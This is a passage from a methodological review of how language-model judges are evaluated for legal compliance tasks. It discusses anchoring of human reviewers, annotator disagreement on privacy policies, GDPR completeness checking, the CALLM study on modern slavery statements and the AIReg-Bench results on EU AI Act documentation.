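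Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, tried to prevent such mistakes with pop-up warnings that appeared when a student took unusually long over a link or went back to change a decision. In a 2017 pilot, nine students who received the warnings averaged 96% recall, compared with 78% for five who did not. But the groups were tiny, more students in the unwarned group had failed to finish, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Everyone began with the same list, so the group with the higher final recall should also have gained more correct links, but the paper reports a larger gain for the unwarned group, 1.6 links compared with 1.2.

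### Suggestions from a language model

The students who did the tracing used older software that ranked links by shared words. Language models produce more plausible suggestions, which reviewers may find harder to reject. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement "anchoring".

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had some groups of online workers label text unaided and showed other groups labels suggested by a language model. The main task for the 410 workers was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York, using 20 themes such as mistrust or family influence. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

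Majorities of annotators who had not seen GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the themes it suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

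The suggestions did not save time either. Unaided annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed about them, so some of the changes may have been improvements. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task with less room for interpretation, checking greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors in some.

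Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the on-screen definitions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Missing an exception that cancels a commitment is more like this last kind of error than like a typo. The 31% comes from very few tables. Every worker also saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the suggestion from the difficulty of the rules.

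Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors but also rejected more correct values. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. When workers had to supply the right value before rejecting a wrong one, they missed more errors but made fewer unnecessary changes, so their accuracy did not fall. That would be worse for compliance work, where a false pass usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. A review form that requires a written reason for overturning a pass, but none for confirming it, could have the same effect.

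Lawyers and auditors know the rules better than online workers do and might catch more of these errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* leaves open whether experts would be less prone to anchoring. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated legal citations said they checked AI output more often. Their answers don't show how many errors they catch. The paper recommends studying practising advocates and judicial officers to see whether professional experience reduces overreliance on AI.

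### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Anchoring can also inflate a model's measured accuracy when researchers score it against the reviewed labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen the model's suggestions. A Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

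This could also affect compliance judgments. The lenient judge from the first section disagreed with the experts on 19 of 100 requirements, and 17 of those disagreements were false passes. If the experts had seen its verdicts first, they might have accepted, say, 10 of the 19 wrong verdicts, nine of them false passes and one a wrong failure.

| | Experts judge independently | Experts see the verdicts first |
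|---|---|---|
| Gaps the experts record | 30 | 22 |
| Agreement with the judge | 81% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Share of recorded gaps the judge catches | 43% | 64% |
| False passes | 17 | 8 |

The judge has not improved, but the new labels miss nine real gaps. They would also penalise a better judge, since one that reproduced the experts' independent verdicts exactly would score 90%, one point below the lenient judge. Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors, as in the first section, would not solve this, because the correction relies on the same labels. The corrected rate would be 78%, compared with 70% in the experts' independent verdicts.

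High agreement among expert annotators does not show that they judged independently. If several of them see the same suggestion and follow it, they agree with one another more often, and an agreement score such as Krippendorff's alpha goes up. Readers of a benchmark therefore need to know whether the annotators saw any model output before choosing their labels.

### Designing the review

The simplest protection is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what texts reveal about their writers, annotators labelled the texts before seeing the model's answers. An expert later reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. Seeing the model's answers was still useful, because the model found some examples that the annotators had overlooked.

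The unaided group in Schroeder and colleagues' study is good evidence that hiding the model's suggestions keeps them from influencing an annotator's first verdict. It doesn't show how people behave once they see the model's answer, so researchers should keep the first verdicts and report scores against them too. An expert who reviews only disagreements will also miss any error that the annotator and the model share, such as overlooking the same exception in a policy.

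It is safer to label a benchmark without any help from the model. For the car project, Niu and colleagues had their two annotators practise on 100 links and then review the full set independently. Reviewers also need the right material. In an experiment with 33 people, Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (*Vetting automatically generated trace links*, 2018) found that the text of the two linked items helped more than information about the items' context.

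Seeded errors are mistakes that an organiser plants among the verdicts to measure how many a reviewer catches. The results of Beck and colleagues' experiment show that the choice of errors matters, though the experiment did not test whether seeding improves a review. With 17 false passes, a reviewer who catches 82% would miss about 3, while one who catches 31% would miss about 12. Seeding a review with typos could therefore make it look far more reliable than it is. Better seeds for a policy review would be false passes like those that judges produce, such as a pass for a commitment with an exception that defeats it.

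Reviewers also need to check what the machine did not flag, which in tracing means looking for links it failed to propose. Two of Kong's students received lists of only seven links and had to search for the rest themselves. They ended with 10 and 13 more correct links, but also 10 and 17 more false ones. Kong concludes that tools should avoid such short lists, because students made more mistakes once they began searching. Yet these two had the largest F2 gains of all 13 students, at 38 and 43 points.

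When an LLM judge looks for gaps in a policy, it passes every case it doesn't flag. An auditor could reread a random sample of these passes without seeing the judge's reasoning. In the example, a sample of 20 from the 85 passes would contain four false ones on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. But an auditor who recognised only 31% of the missed gaps would notice about one of the four.

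## Privacy policies and other corporate documents checked against the law

Nearly every website has a privacy policy, and the GDPR lists what one must contain, so researchers often use these policies to test compliance software. They score the software against human readings of the same policies, which can differ a good deal from one reader to another.

### How far human readers agree

*The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) introduced OPP-115, a public collection of 115 labelled privacy policies from US companies. Ten law students did the labelling. Three of them read each policy independently, taking 72 minutes on average. In each paragraph-length segment, they marked every data practice they found and assigned it to one of ten categories, such as data security or sharing with third parties. They also recorded details, such as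 the type of information and the purpose, and could choose "unspecified" where the policy was vague.

Agreement varied widely by category. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more raters, was 0.91 for Do Not Track (a browser signal asking websites not to track the user), 0.76 for both collection and third-party sharing, 0.61 for users' choices and 0.55 for data retention. Do Not Track was probably easy to label because policies use that phrase, so a keyword search would find it too. Wilson and colleagues caution that the usual scales for interpreting kappa don't apply, because they calculated kappa for whole segments, while the students had labelled individual practices.

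These figures measure whether the students found the same topic in the same place, which is closer to relevance than to satisfaction. The students had more trouble agreeing on the details. When the researchers merged labels that seemed to describe the same practice, about a third of the merges had no majority for a value, so they recorded that value as "unspecified". In the merged data, "unspecified" can therefore mean either that the policy was vague or that the students disagreed.

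*Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, 2015) compared how privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers interpreted privacy policies. The crowd workers stood in for typical internet users. Everyone answered nine questions about how companies collect, use and keep data, based on six policies from online shops and from news and entertainment companies. The three groups understood some collection and deletion practices the same way. They disagreed most about data sharing, where the experts' readings differed from those of the other two groups and people within each group also disagreed.

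*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016), a larger study by several of the same researchers, measured how often readers disagreed about privacy policies. The researchers asked nine questions about 26 policies from news and shopping websites. Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy read all 26, and ten crowd workers read each one. The table shows the number of policies on which each group failed to reach 80% agreement. For the students, that means fewer than four of the five gave the same answer.

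| Question about the website | Students failed to agree (of 26) | Crowd workers failed to agree (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it collect contact information? | 0 | 1 |
| Does it collect financial information? | 1 | 9 |
| Does it collect location information? | 4 | 12 |
| Does it collect health information? | 0 | 0 |
| Does it share contact information? | 17 | 23 |
| Does it share financial information? | 19 | 20 |
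| Does it share location information? | 5 | 22 |
| Does it share health information? | 1 | 2 |
| Can users have their data deleted? | 7 | 14 |

The students failed to agree in 54 of 234 cases, and 42 of those were about sharing. This may be partly because the sharing questions offered more possible answers, such as sharing only with the user's explicit consent. In 103 of the 180 cases where they agreed, the students agreed that the policy was unclear or didn't address the question. That explains the good results for health information, which these websites' policies rarely mention.

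When at least 80% of the crowd workers agreed on an answer, their answer matched the students' 96% of the time. But the researchers could calculate this only for questions on which the students agreed, so the figure excludes the 54 disputed cases. A benchmark that drops disputed items will make any judge look better than it would on a full set of policies. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from OPP-115 in *Taking disagreements into consideration*. They compared labels from individual students, from pairs and from all three, and found that the choice of labels significantly affected the classification results. They warn that ignoring disagreement can misrepresent a model's accuracy.

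Zarsky (2022), in *Serious Notice*, draws a stronger conclusion from Reidenberg and colleagues' findings. Zarsky argues that if trained experts give conflicting answers, it is doubtful that people can rely on software, which would arguably do worse. This was a reasonable worry about the software of the time, though Zarsky allowed that better technology might resolve it. But expert disagreement limits what researchers can measure more than it limits what a machine can do. If a policy is ambiguous, "unclear" is a useful answer, and a language model could give it more consistently than five human readers. Researchers can't, though, use the disputed cases to show that the model's "yes" or "no" is right. Zarsky also reports that Reidenberg and colleagues favoured having governments approve standard wording that companies can copy into their policies. Such wording would be easier for both people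 and software to interpret.

### A complete policy may still break the law

For *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies*, Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021) worked with lawyers from Linklaters to turn the GDPR's rules on privacy policies into a checklist. The checklist covers 56 types of information, such as the purpose of processing or the right to erasure, and has 23 criteria for deciding which of them a policy must include. Some criteria are conditional. For example, a policy that gives consent as a legal basis for using personal data must also mention the right to withdraw that consent. The team spent about 30 hours in meetings with three specialists, who discussed the model behind the checklist until they agreed on it.

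The software represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, then uses trained classifiers and similarity scores to identify which types of information the sentence contains. Next, it applies if-then rules to everything it found in the policy and reports any criterion the policy violates.

Amaral and colleagues collected 234 policies from the fund industry and kept 48 for testing. These 48 contained 334 violations. The software found 300, missed 34 and raised 23 false alarms, so its precision was 92.9% and its recall 89.8%. The researchers counted violations as the positives, so recall here is the share of violations the software found. Keyword search did much worse, especially on recall.

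The software predates the current generation of language models, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. They may also be hard to repeat in other industries, because policies from a single industry tend to resemble one another.

The task was also easier than judging compliance. Amaral and colleagues call a policy "complete" rather than "compliant" because their software detects only whether the required information is present. Their example of a complete policy, for a Japanese bank, contains the words "By accepting this policy, you expressly consent", followed by a broad description of how the bank's group may process the data. The annotations count this as consent to transferring data outside Europe. But the GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given, and a company that asks for it in a longer document must keep the request clearly separate from other matters. A lawyer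 might well find this consent invalid, even though a completeness check would pass it.

Mistakes in the first step can cause the second to miss gaps in the policy. If a classifier wrongly labels a sentence as a mention of the right to withdraw consent, the software will treat the right as present. If the classifier overlooks the sentence that gives consent as a legal basis, the software won't check whether the policy mentions the right.

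Members of the same group later worked on data processing agreements, the contracts that the GDPR requires between a controller, which decides how and why to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this work. One combined classifiers with embeddings, comparing every sentence in the agreement with every rule. The other broke both down into semantic frames, which record elements such as who must do what, and then compared the frames.

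Embeddings had trouble with facts that satisfy a rule without resembling it. Hassani and colleagues give the example of an agreement that names Sefer University as the controller and Levico Accounting as the processor. This meets the requirement to identify both parties, but the cosine similarity is low because a list of names has little in common with a rule about naming them.

### When the condition is somewhere else

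Most of this earlier software examined one sentence at a time, and Hassani and colleagues show why that fails. A sentence that begins "These measures include" is unclear without the one before it, which in their example concerns the protection of buildings. A policy may define "personal data" near the top and rely on the definition throughout. A clause may allow disclosure to anyone who meets the requirements in "subsection (3)", so its effect depends on a passage outside the sentence being examined.

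Combining many sentence verdicts into one verdict on the policy adds another problem. The policies that Amaral and colleagues collected have 85 sentences on average. Suppose a program decides that a policy mentions a right if any one of its sentences seems to, and that it wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant sentences. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a policy that never mentions the right is

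1 − 0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 57%

A program that is 99% accurate on sentences could therefore pass more than half of the policies with this gap. At 99.9% accuracy, it would still pass about 8%, so accuracy on sentences is a poor guide to accuracy on documents. But Amaral and colleagues' software missed only about 10% of violations, presumably because most sentences in a policy look nothing like the missing one.

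Hassani and colleagues instead gave language models whole paragraphs of data processing agreements and asked for a verdict with a justification. The wider context improved results by as much as 40% compared with single sentences, although accuracy differed considerably between models. The experiments were preliminary and used models from early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain may be different now.

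Some conditions still can't be checked from a single paragraph. Amaral and colleagues point out that consent and the right to withdraw it usually appear in different parts of a policy. Wilson and colleagues' crowdsourcing study describes policies that promise in one section not to share data and list exceptions in a later one. Koreeda and Manning's contract software failed to handle exceptions of this kind.

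One response is to rewrite the text before splitting it. In *A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements* (2025), Das, Deb and colleagues use a language model to replace words such as "it" and "this" with the nouns they stand for, mark cross-references, and keep each "unless" clause with the statement it limits. This should help with most of the problems Hassani and colleagues describe. It is less likely to help when an exception is a separate statement several pages away from the one it limits, because nothing in the wording connects the two.

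Another option is to pick out the relevant paragraphs. Wilson and colleagues trained software to highlight the five paragraphs most relevant to each question, in policies that averaged about 41 paragraphs. The highlights included 91% of the paragraphs that the graduate students had relied on, and crowd workers were 98% accurate both with and without them. But the crowd workers could still read the rest of the policy, which a language model given only the five paragraphs can't do. Nearly half of the workers reported that they always read some text outside the highlights, and nearly all the others did so when the highlights didn't contain the answer.

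Most privacy policies no longer have to be shortened to fit a language model's input. BERT, a model that many earlier researchers used, could read only 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred words. The policies in OPP-115 average about 2,300 words, and by 2024 some models accepted 128,000 tokens. A model that receives the whole policy may still fail to connect a promise with an exception on another page. Researchers can test this only with policies that put the promise and the exception in separate places.

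### Splitting a law into separate rules

A model that sees the whole policy can still misjudge it if the requirement contains several duties. In an example from Hassani and colleagues, a notice of a data breach must include the nature of the breach, the contact details of the data protection officer, the likely consequences, and the measures taken in response. The agreement under review covers only the nature of the breach. A classifier that assigns one label per rule can't indicate partial compliance, and may report a match because the agreement and the rule share so much wording. A generative model can answer that the agreement meets only one part of the rule.

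The rule can be split into four questions, one for each part, and the agreement passes only if the judge answers yes to all four. The table shows how often the agreement would pass, assuming errors on the four parts are independent. The careful judge is right about each part 95% of the time. The lenient judge, modelled on the one in the first section, passes 97% of the parts that are present and 57% of those that are missing.

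| What the agreement contains | Careful judge passes it | Lenient judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 81% | 89% |
| Three of the four | 4% | 52% |
| Two of the four | 0.2% | 31% |

When a rule is split into its parts, a careful judge passes almost no incomplete agreements but wrongly fails about a fifth of the complete ones, which is often a good trade in compliance work. A lenient judge still passes an agreement missing just one required part about half the time, because splitting the rule shows the judge what to look for but doesn't make it stricter about what it accepts.

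Someone also has to split the law or standard into separate duties, and people don't always agree on the result. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents Policy→Tests, a system that uses language models to turn laws and standards into "atomic" rules, each containing a single duty. Each rule has separate fields for who must act, what they must do, any conditions and exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. The system doesn't judge whether a company's documents comply. The researchers applied it to texts including parts of the EU AI Act, the HIPAA privacy rule, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and Microsoft's responsible AI standard.

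For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The two agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (kappa 0.83) and fairly well on whether anyone could test it (0.76). They agreed less on which harm the rule was meant to prevent (0.64) and on whom it applied to (Krippendorff's alpha 0.63). Whom a rule applies to matters a good deal for compliance, because a policy can't breach a rule that applies only to someone else.

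The system produced at least one rule for 71% to 76% of the passages containing rules in three of the documents, but for only 55% of those in the AI Act. The AI Act figure is uncertain because it comes from just 20 passages. Omissions at this stage are hard to notice later because a judge working from the list of rules won't check for a missing duty, and a policy that doesn't address it can still get a perfect score.

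Coverage also depended on the model. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini covered 93% of passages and the older GPT-4o-mini 89%. The researchers then added a step in which one language model criticised the rules and another repaired them. This raised GPT-5-mini's coverage to 94% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 80%. The paper's text nevertheless describes an improvement for both.

Laws needed context as much as policies did. When given single sentences, the system produced rules without their qualifiers, and it worked best with whole paragraphs. Even then, it sometimes dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, or failed to distinguish clearly between "may", "should" and "shall". These distinctions also matter for the discretionary wording in AI companies' safety policies.

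Removing duplicate rules can also lose a requirement. Datla and colleagues describe two rules drawn from the AI Act's provisions on using sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems. One requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough. The other requires their records to explain why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The system merged the two into a single obligation, but a provider could write an explanation without checking the alternatives, and a judge using a merged rule might accept that.

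Some duties are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions. A language model in the system rated 86% of the HIPAA rules as testable, but only a third of the AI Act rules.

### Modern slavery statements, rule by rule

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires companies to publish statements on how they assess and address the risk of slavery in their operations and supply chains. The statements are often vague and promotional, so reviewers have to separate what a company does from what it claims to care about. AIMS.au is a dataset of 5,731 such statements in which annotators labelled sentences according to the Act's reporting criteria.

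Experts wrote rules for each criterion to help distinguish relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. For the remediation criterion, a relevant sentence describes what the company did about actual cases of slavery, or what it would do if it found one. Steps to reduce the risk of slavery don't count, because they belong to a different criterion. The rules also give examples of irrelevant text, such as "We understand the importance of workers knowing their rights", which expresses an attitude but doesn't commit the company to anything.

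Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, used this dataset to train CALLM, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. CALLM receives a sentence, the surrounding text and the rules for one criterion, then works through the rules and answers yes or no. During training, it generated several answers to each question and learned to favour those with higher scores. Half of the score was for following the required format and a quarter was for the right answer. The last quarter came from the Compliance Alignment Judge, or CA-Judge, a separate language model that rates how faithfully an answer's reasoning applies the rules but does not issue its own verdict on the company.

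The table compares the F1 scores of CALLM, the same small model trained without the CA-Judge, and GPT-4o given three worked examples.

| Criterion | GPT-4o with examples | Trained without CA-Judge | CALLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the governing body | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Signature | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Company structure | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Operations | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Supply chains | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
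| Description of risks | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Remediation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Effectiveness of the actions | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Adding the CA-Judge improved the small model on all nine criteria, which is good evidence that feedback on rule-by-rule reasoning helps. The advantage over GPT-4o is less secure, because GPT-4o did better on five of the nine criteria and would have had the higher average if the description of risks were excluded. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. CALLM scored about the same on British and Canadian statements (0.62 for each) as on Australian ones, although GPT-4o scored almost the same as CALLM on the Canadian set.

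An average F1 of 0.64 still means many errors. The scores are for individual sentences, so they don't show how often the model would judge a whole statement correctly. Xu and colleagues also don't report how often human annotators agreed on these labels, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from criteria that people would also disagree on.

The researchers also compared the quality of the models' reasoning. CALLM averaged 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.53 when scored by the CA-Judge, but CALLM had been trained to score well with this judge. A blind comparison by five volunteers, two of whom knew the field, is more informative. They read 54 pairs of answers and preferred CALLM's in 200 of 270 votes.

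Xu and colleagues also describe the agreement between the volunteers and the CA-Judge as strong, because both favoured the same model on seven of the nine criteria. However, the CA-Judge favoured CALLM on all nine, so a judge that always chose CALLM, regardless of what it read, would have matched the volunteers just as often.

Preferring an explanation also doesn't show that a reader would catch a mistake in it. Xu and colleagues intend CALLM's reasoning to inform a human reviewer, who makes the final decision, and they warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They didn't test whether reading this reasoning improves reviewers' decisions. The anchoring experiments in the previous section suggest that a well-argued wrong answer could make those decisions worse.

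In one of CALLM's listed failures, it is hard to say whether CALLM or the reference label is wrong. A group of bus companies stated that its report "was approved by the boards of the three reporting entities". CALLM counted this as valid approval, but the reference label is "no". The CA-Judge also disagreed with CALLM, partly because "boards" might not mean the principal governing body. But the Act lets the governing bodies of all the companies in a joint statement approve it, so many readers would agree with CALLM. The label may apply only to a nearby fragment that lists the companies' names. If so, "no" is correct for the fragment, but an auditor who applied it to the whole statement would reject an approval that appears valid.

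## AIReg-Bench: technical documentation judged against the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models matched human labels and how often the humans agreed with each other, using the same documents for both. The modern slavery study in the previous section reported only the first. The benchmark covers the EU AI Act, which places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set credit scores. A company must assess such a system's compliance before selling it in the EU. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, which helps explain the interest in having language models do part of the work.

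### Writing the test documents

Assessors rely mainly on technical documentation, in which the provider describes how it built and tested the system. Companies rarely publish these documents, and paying experts to write new ones is expensive. Marino and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems.

The model first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, including traffic safety, exam monitoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. For each system it then wrote a "compliance profile", a short note on whether and how the system breaches one article of the Act. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit the profile, from the provider's point of view and without stating whether the system complies. The researchers steered 80 excerpts towards a breach and 40 towards compliance. Each excerpt addresses one of five articles, which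 cover risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

One excerpt describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts road hazards. Its training data come mostly from wealthy central districts, so it underestimates danger in the suburbs. This is the planted breach, because Article 10 requires representative data.

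Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student scored the excerpts. They attended a training session and were told to study the Act for an hour and not to use language models. Three of them read each excerpt without seeing the profile and scored the probability that it showed compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible each excerpt was as real documentation, and 77% of those ratings were 4 or 5.

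The reference label for each excerpt is the median of the three compliance scores, regardless of whether the excerpt was written to contain a breach. At least 34 of the annotators' 154 scores of 4 or 5 went to excerpts that were meant to contain one, because the 40 excerpts written to comply received only 120 scores in total. GPT-4.1-mini may have failed to write the breach into the text, or the annotators may have found it acceptable or overlooked it. If they overlooked it, the benchmark penalises a model that detects it.

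### Where the annotators disagreed

Krippendorff's alpha for the six annotators' compliance scores was 0.651, just below the level that researchers conventionally accept even for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored 0.92 points too low on average and another who scored 0.60 too high. Without them, alpha would be 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept all six to avoid choosing their experts after seeing the results. These two annotators were about 1.5 points apart, a wider gap than the just under one point between the most lenient and the strictest of the ten models tested.

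The largest disagreement was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which the three annotators scored 1, 5 and 5. The reference label is the median, 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off despite matching one annotator. If either of the other two had also answered 1, the label would have been 1. The median alone doesn't show how close the decision was, and few annotators used the option to mark an excerpt as difficult.

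Annotators disagreed most, on average, about Articles 10 and 15. One possible reason is that the minimum for compliance was unclear. The annotator who gave SafeRoute a 2, when the other two gave it a 3, explained that Article 10 "has few brightline requirements". Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to make it more concrete were unfinished.

The scale may have added to the confusion. Annotators were meant to rate the probability of compliance, but one who gave SafeRoute a 3 wrote that the system "does not fully comply", which, taken literally, should mean a low score. That annotator seems to have used 3 to mean partial compliance, while others may have used it to mean that they were unsure.

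### Ten models against the median

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions as the annotators, along with the text of the relevant article. Only the annotators could look things up. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a model scored above (+) or below (−) the median annotator. For F1, scores of 4 and 5 count as a pass and lower scores as a fail.

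| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean error | Bias | Scored too high | Scored too low | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.23 | 10% | 30% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.07 | 17% | 26% | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.24 | 31% | 11% | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.46 | 43% | 5% | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.15 | 20% | 33% | 0.845 |
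| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | +0.49 | 43% | 4% | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | −0.11 | 23% | 36% | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.19 | 21% | 41% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | +0.26 | 39% | 21% | 0.796 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.74 | 54% | 2% | 0.736 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was more than one point away on only seven. According to the paper's text, it also had the lowest mean error, but the table shows that GPT-5's was lower by a total of one point over all 120 excerpts, so the two are effectively tied.

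On average, five models scored too high and five too low. OpenAI's o3 mini was the most lenient, scoring above the annotators' median score on 54% of excerpts and below it on 2%. Its F1 implies that about four in ten of its passes were false. If the medians were distributed like the individual scores, it passed about half of the excerpts that the annotators failed, close to the 17 out of 30 for the invented lenient judge in the first section. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 12 excerpts too high, so it gave at most 12 false passes.

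The lenient models often ranked the documents well. The rank correlation with the annotators was 0.798 for o3 mini and 0.779 for Claude Sonnet 4, although o3 mini's kappa was much lower. GPT-4o's rank correlation was 0.842, slightly above GPT-5's. An auditor could use o3 mini or GPT-4o to decide which documents to read first, but shouldn't treat a score of 4 from either model as a pass.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 came seventh and eighth on kappa, but first and joint third on F1. Both tended to score too low, but many of those errors evidently didn't turn a pass into a fail. F1 is more relevant than kappa for a company that needs a pass-or-fail verdict, though a count of false passes would be even better.

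### The "harsh" prompt

In the standard prompt, Marino and colleagues asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". They also tried asking GPT-4o for critical scores that were "harsh but fair". The model's bias fell from 0.46 to 0.13, but its mean error rose from 0.56 to 0.64, its kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.72, and it ranked the excerpts less accurately.

The published averages are enough to work out the total errors in each direction over the 120 excerpts.

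| | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Points too high | 61 | 46 |
| Points too low | 6 | 31 |
| Total error | 67 | 77 |
| Net (too high minus too low) | +55 | +15 |

The harsh prompt removed only a quarter of the over-scoring, while under-scoring rose fivefold. Most of the improvement in bias came from new errors that cancelled out old ones in the average. The first section recommended reporting bias, the average signed difference between judge and expert. The mean absolute error should appear beside it, because a developer who looked only at bias would think the prompt had nearly fixed the problem.

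Including the text of the law in the prompt mattered more than telling GPT-4o what tone to take. When the prompt named the article but left out its text, the model's kappa fell to 0.65 and its bias rose to 0.58. With the text but no instruction about tone, its kappa was 0.76, nearly the same as with the standard prompt. These tests covered one model and one harsh wording, so other combinations might work better. Since GPT-4o already ranked documents well, adjusting its scores using expert-labelled examples seems more promising than telling it to be strict.

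### Whether the best models match experts

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 and the annotators' alpha of 0.651 don't show that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with one another. Alpha compares individual annotators, while the kappa compares the model with the median of three annotators' scores, which is steadier because it discards the outlying opinion. The two statistics may also measure the distance between scores differently.

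A rough calculation shows how much the combined score helps. Suppose that alpha is the share of the variation in one annotator's scores that reflects the documents and not the annotator, and that the annotators' errors are independent. The correlation between a new annotator of the same quality and the average of three others would then be

r = α / √((1 + 2α) / 3)

For an alpha of 0.651 this gives 0.74, and for 0.786 it gives 0.85. These benchmarks are only approximate, because the calculation treats a median as an average and weighted kappa as a correlation. By this estimate, five of the ten models did better than a typical member of the team would have, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did as well as its more consistent members would have.

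Marino and colleagues also ran a more direct test, proposed by Calderon and colleagues in 2025. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's scores or that annotator's are closer to the remaining annotators' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for each of three annotators. GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two of the three, and the other seven models passed for none.

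This is the paper's best evidence that a model can match these experts, but it fully supports that claim for only one model. The test covered 60 excerpts. If the three annotators included either of the two outliers, that person would also have been easier to replace.

Only two of the six annotators gave AI regulation as their specialism, so a model that matches this team would not necessarily match an experienced AI Act auditor. Marino and colleagues explain that very few people have expertise in the Act and are willing and able to do long annotation work.

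### Planted faults and real omissions

The prompt for inventing breaches specified "subtle" ones but ruled out any that consisted of missing details, so the documentation usually contains the evidence of a breach. SafeRoute's documentation, for example, states that poorer and suburban areas are underrepresented. It reports that less than 12% of the incident reports came from outlying zones containing about 35% of the road network, and that predicted risk there was 17% too low. A judge has to decide the hard legal question of whether this breaches Article 10, but doesn't have to discover that the data are skewed.

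A real provider might never have checked its data's coverage, or might prefer not to mention it. Its documentation would describe 3.2 million carefully cleaned records but omit where they came from. An auditor would have to notice the omission, and AIReg-Bench gives little indication of whether a model would.

The annotators did criticise some systems for lacking features such as a stop button or a log of intermediate decisions. But according to Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary of their comments, the documentation often gave reasons for these choices. The gap is easy to find when an excerpt explains why a system doesn't log its intermediate steps. Researchers could test how models handle real omissions by deleting one required element from each of the 40 compliant excerpts and asking the models to score them again.

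The benchmark is easier than an audit in other ways. Each excerpt addresses a single article, which the prompt supplies, so the model doesn't have to search for the right provision or connect a commitment with an exception in another document. One model wrote all 120 excerpts from the same instructions, so they are probably more alike than documents from 120 companies would be. Marino and colleagues describe the benchmark as a starting point, not as proof that models are ready for legal practice.

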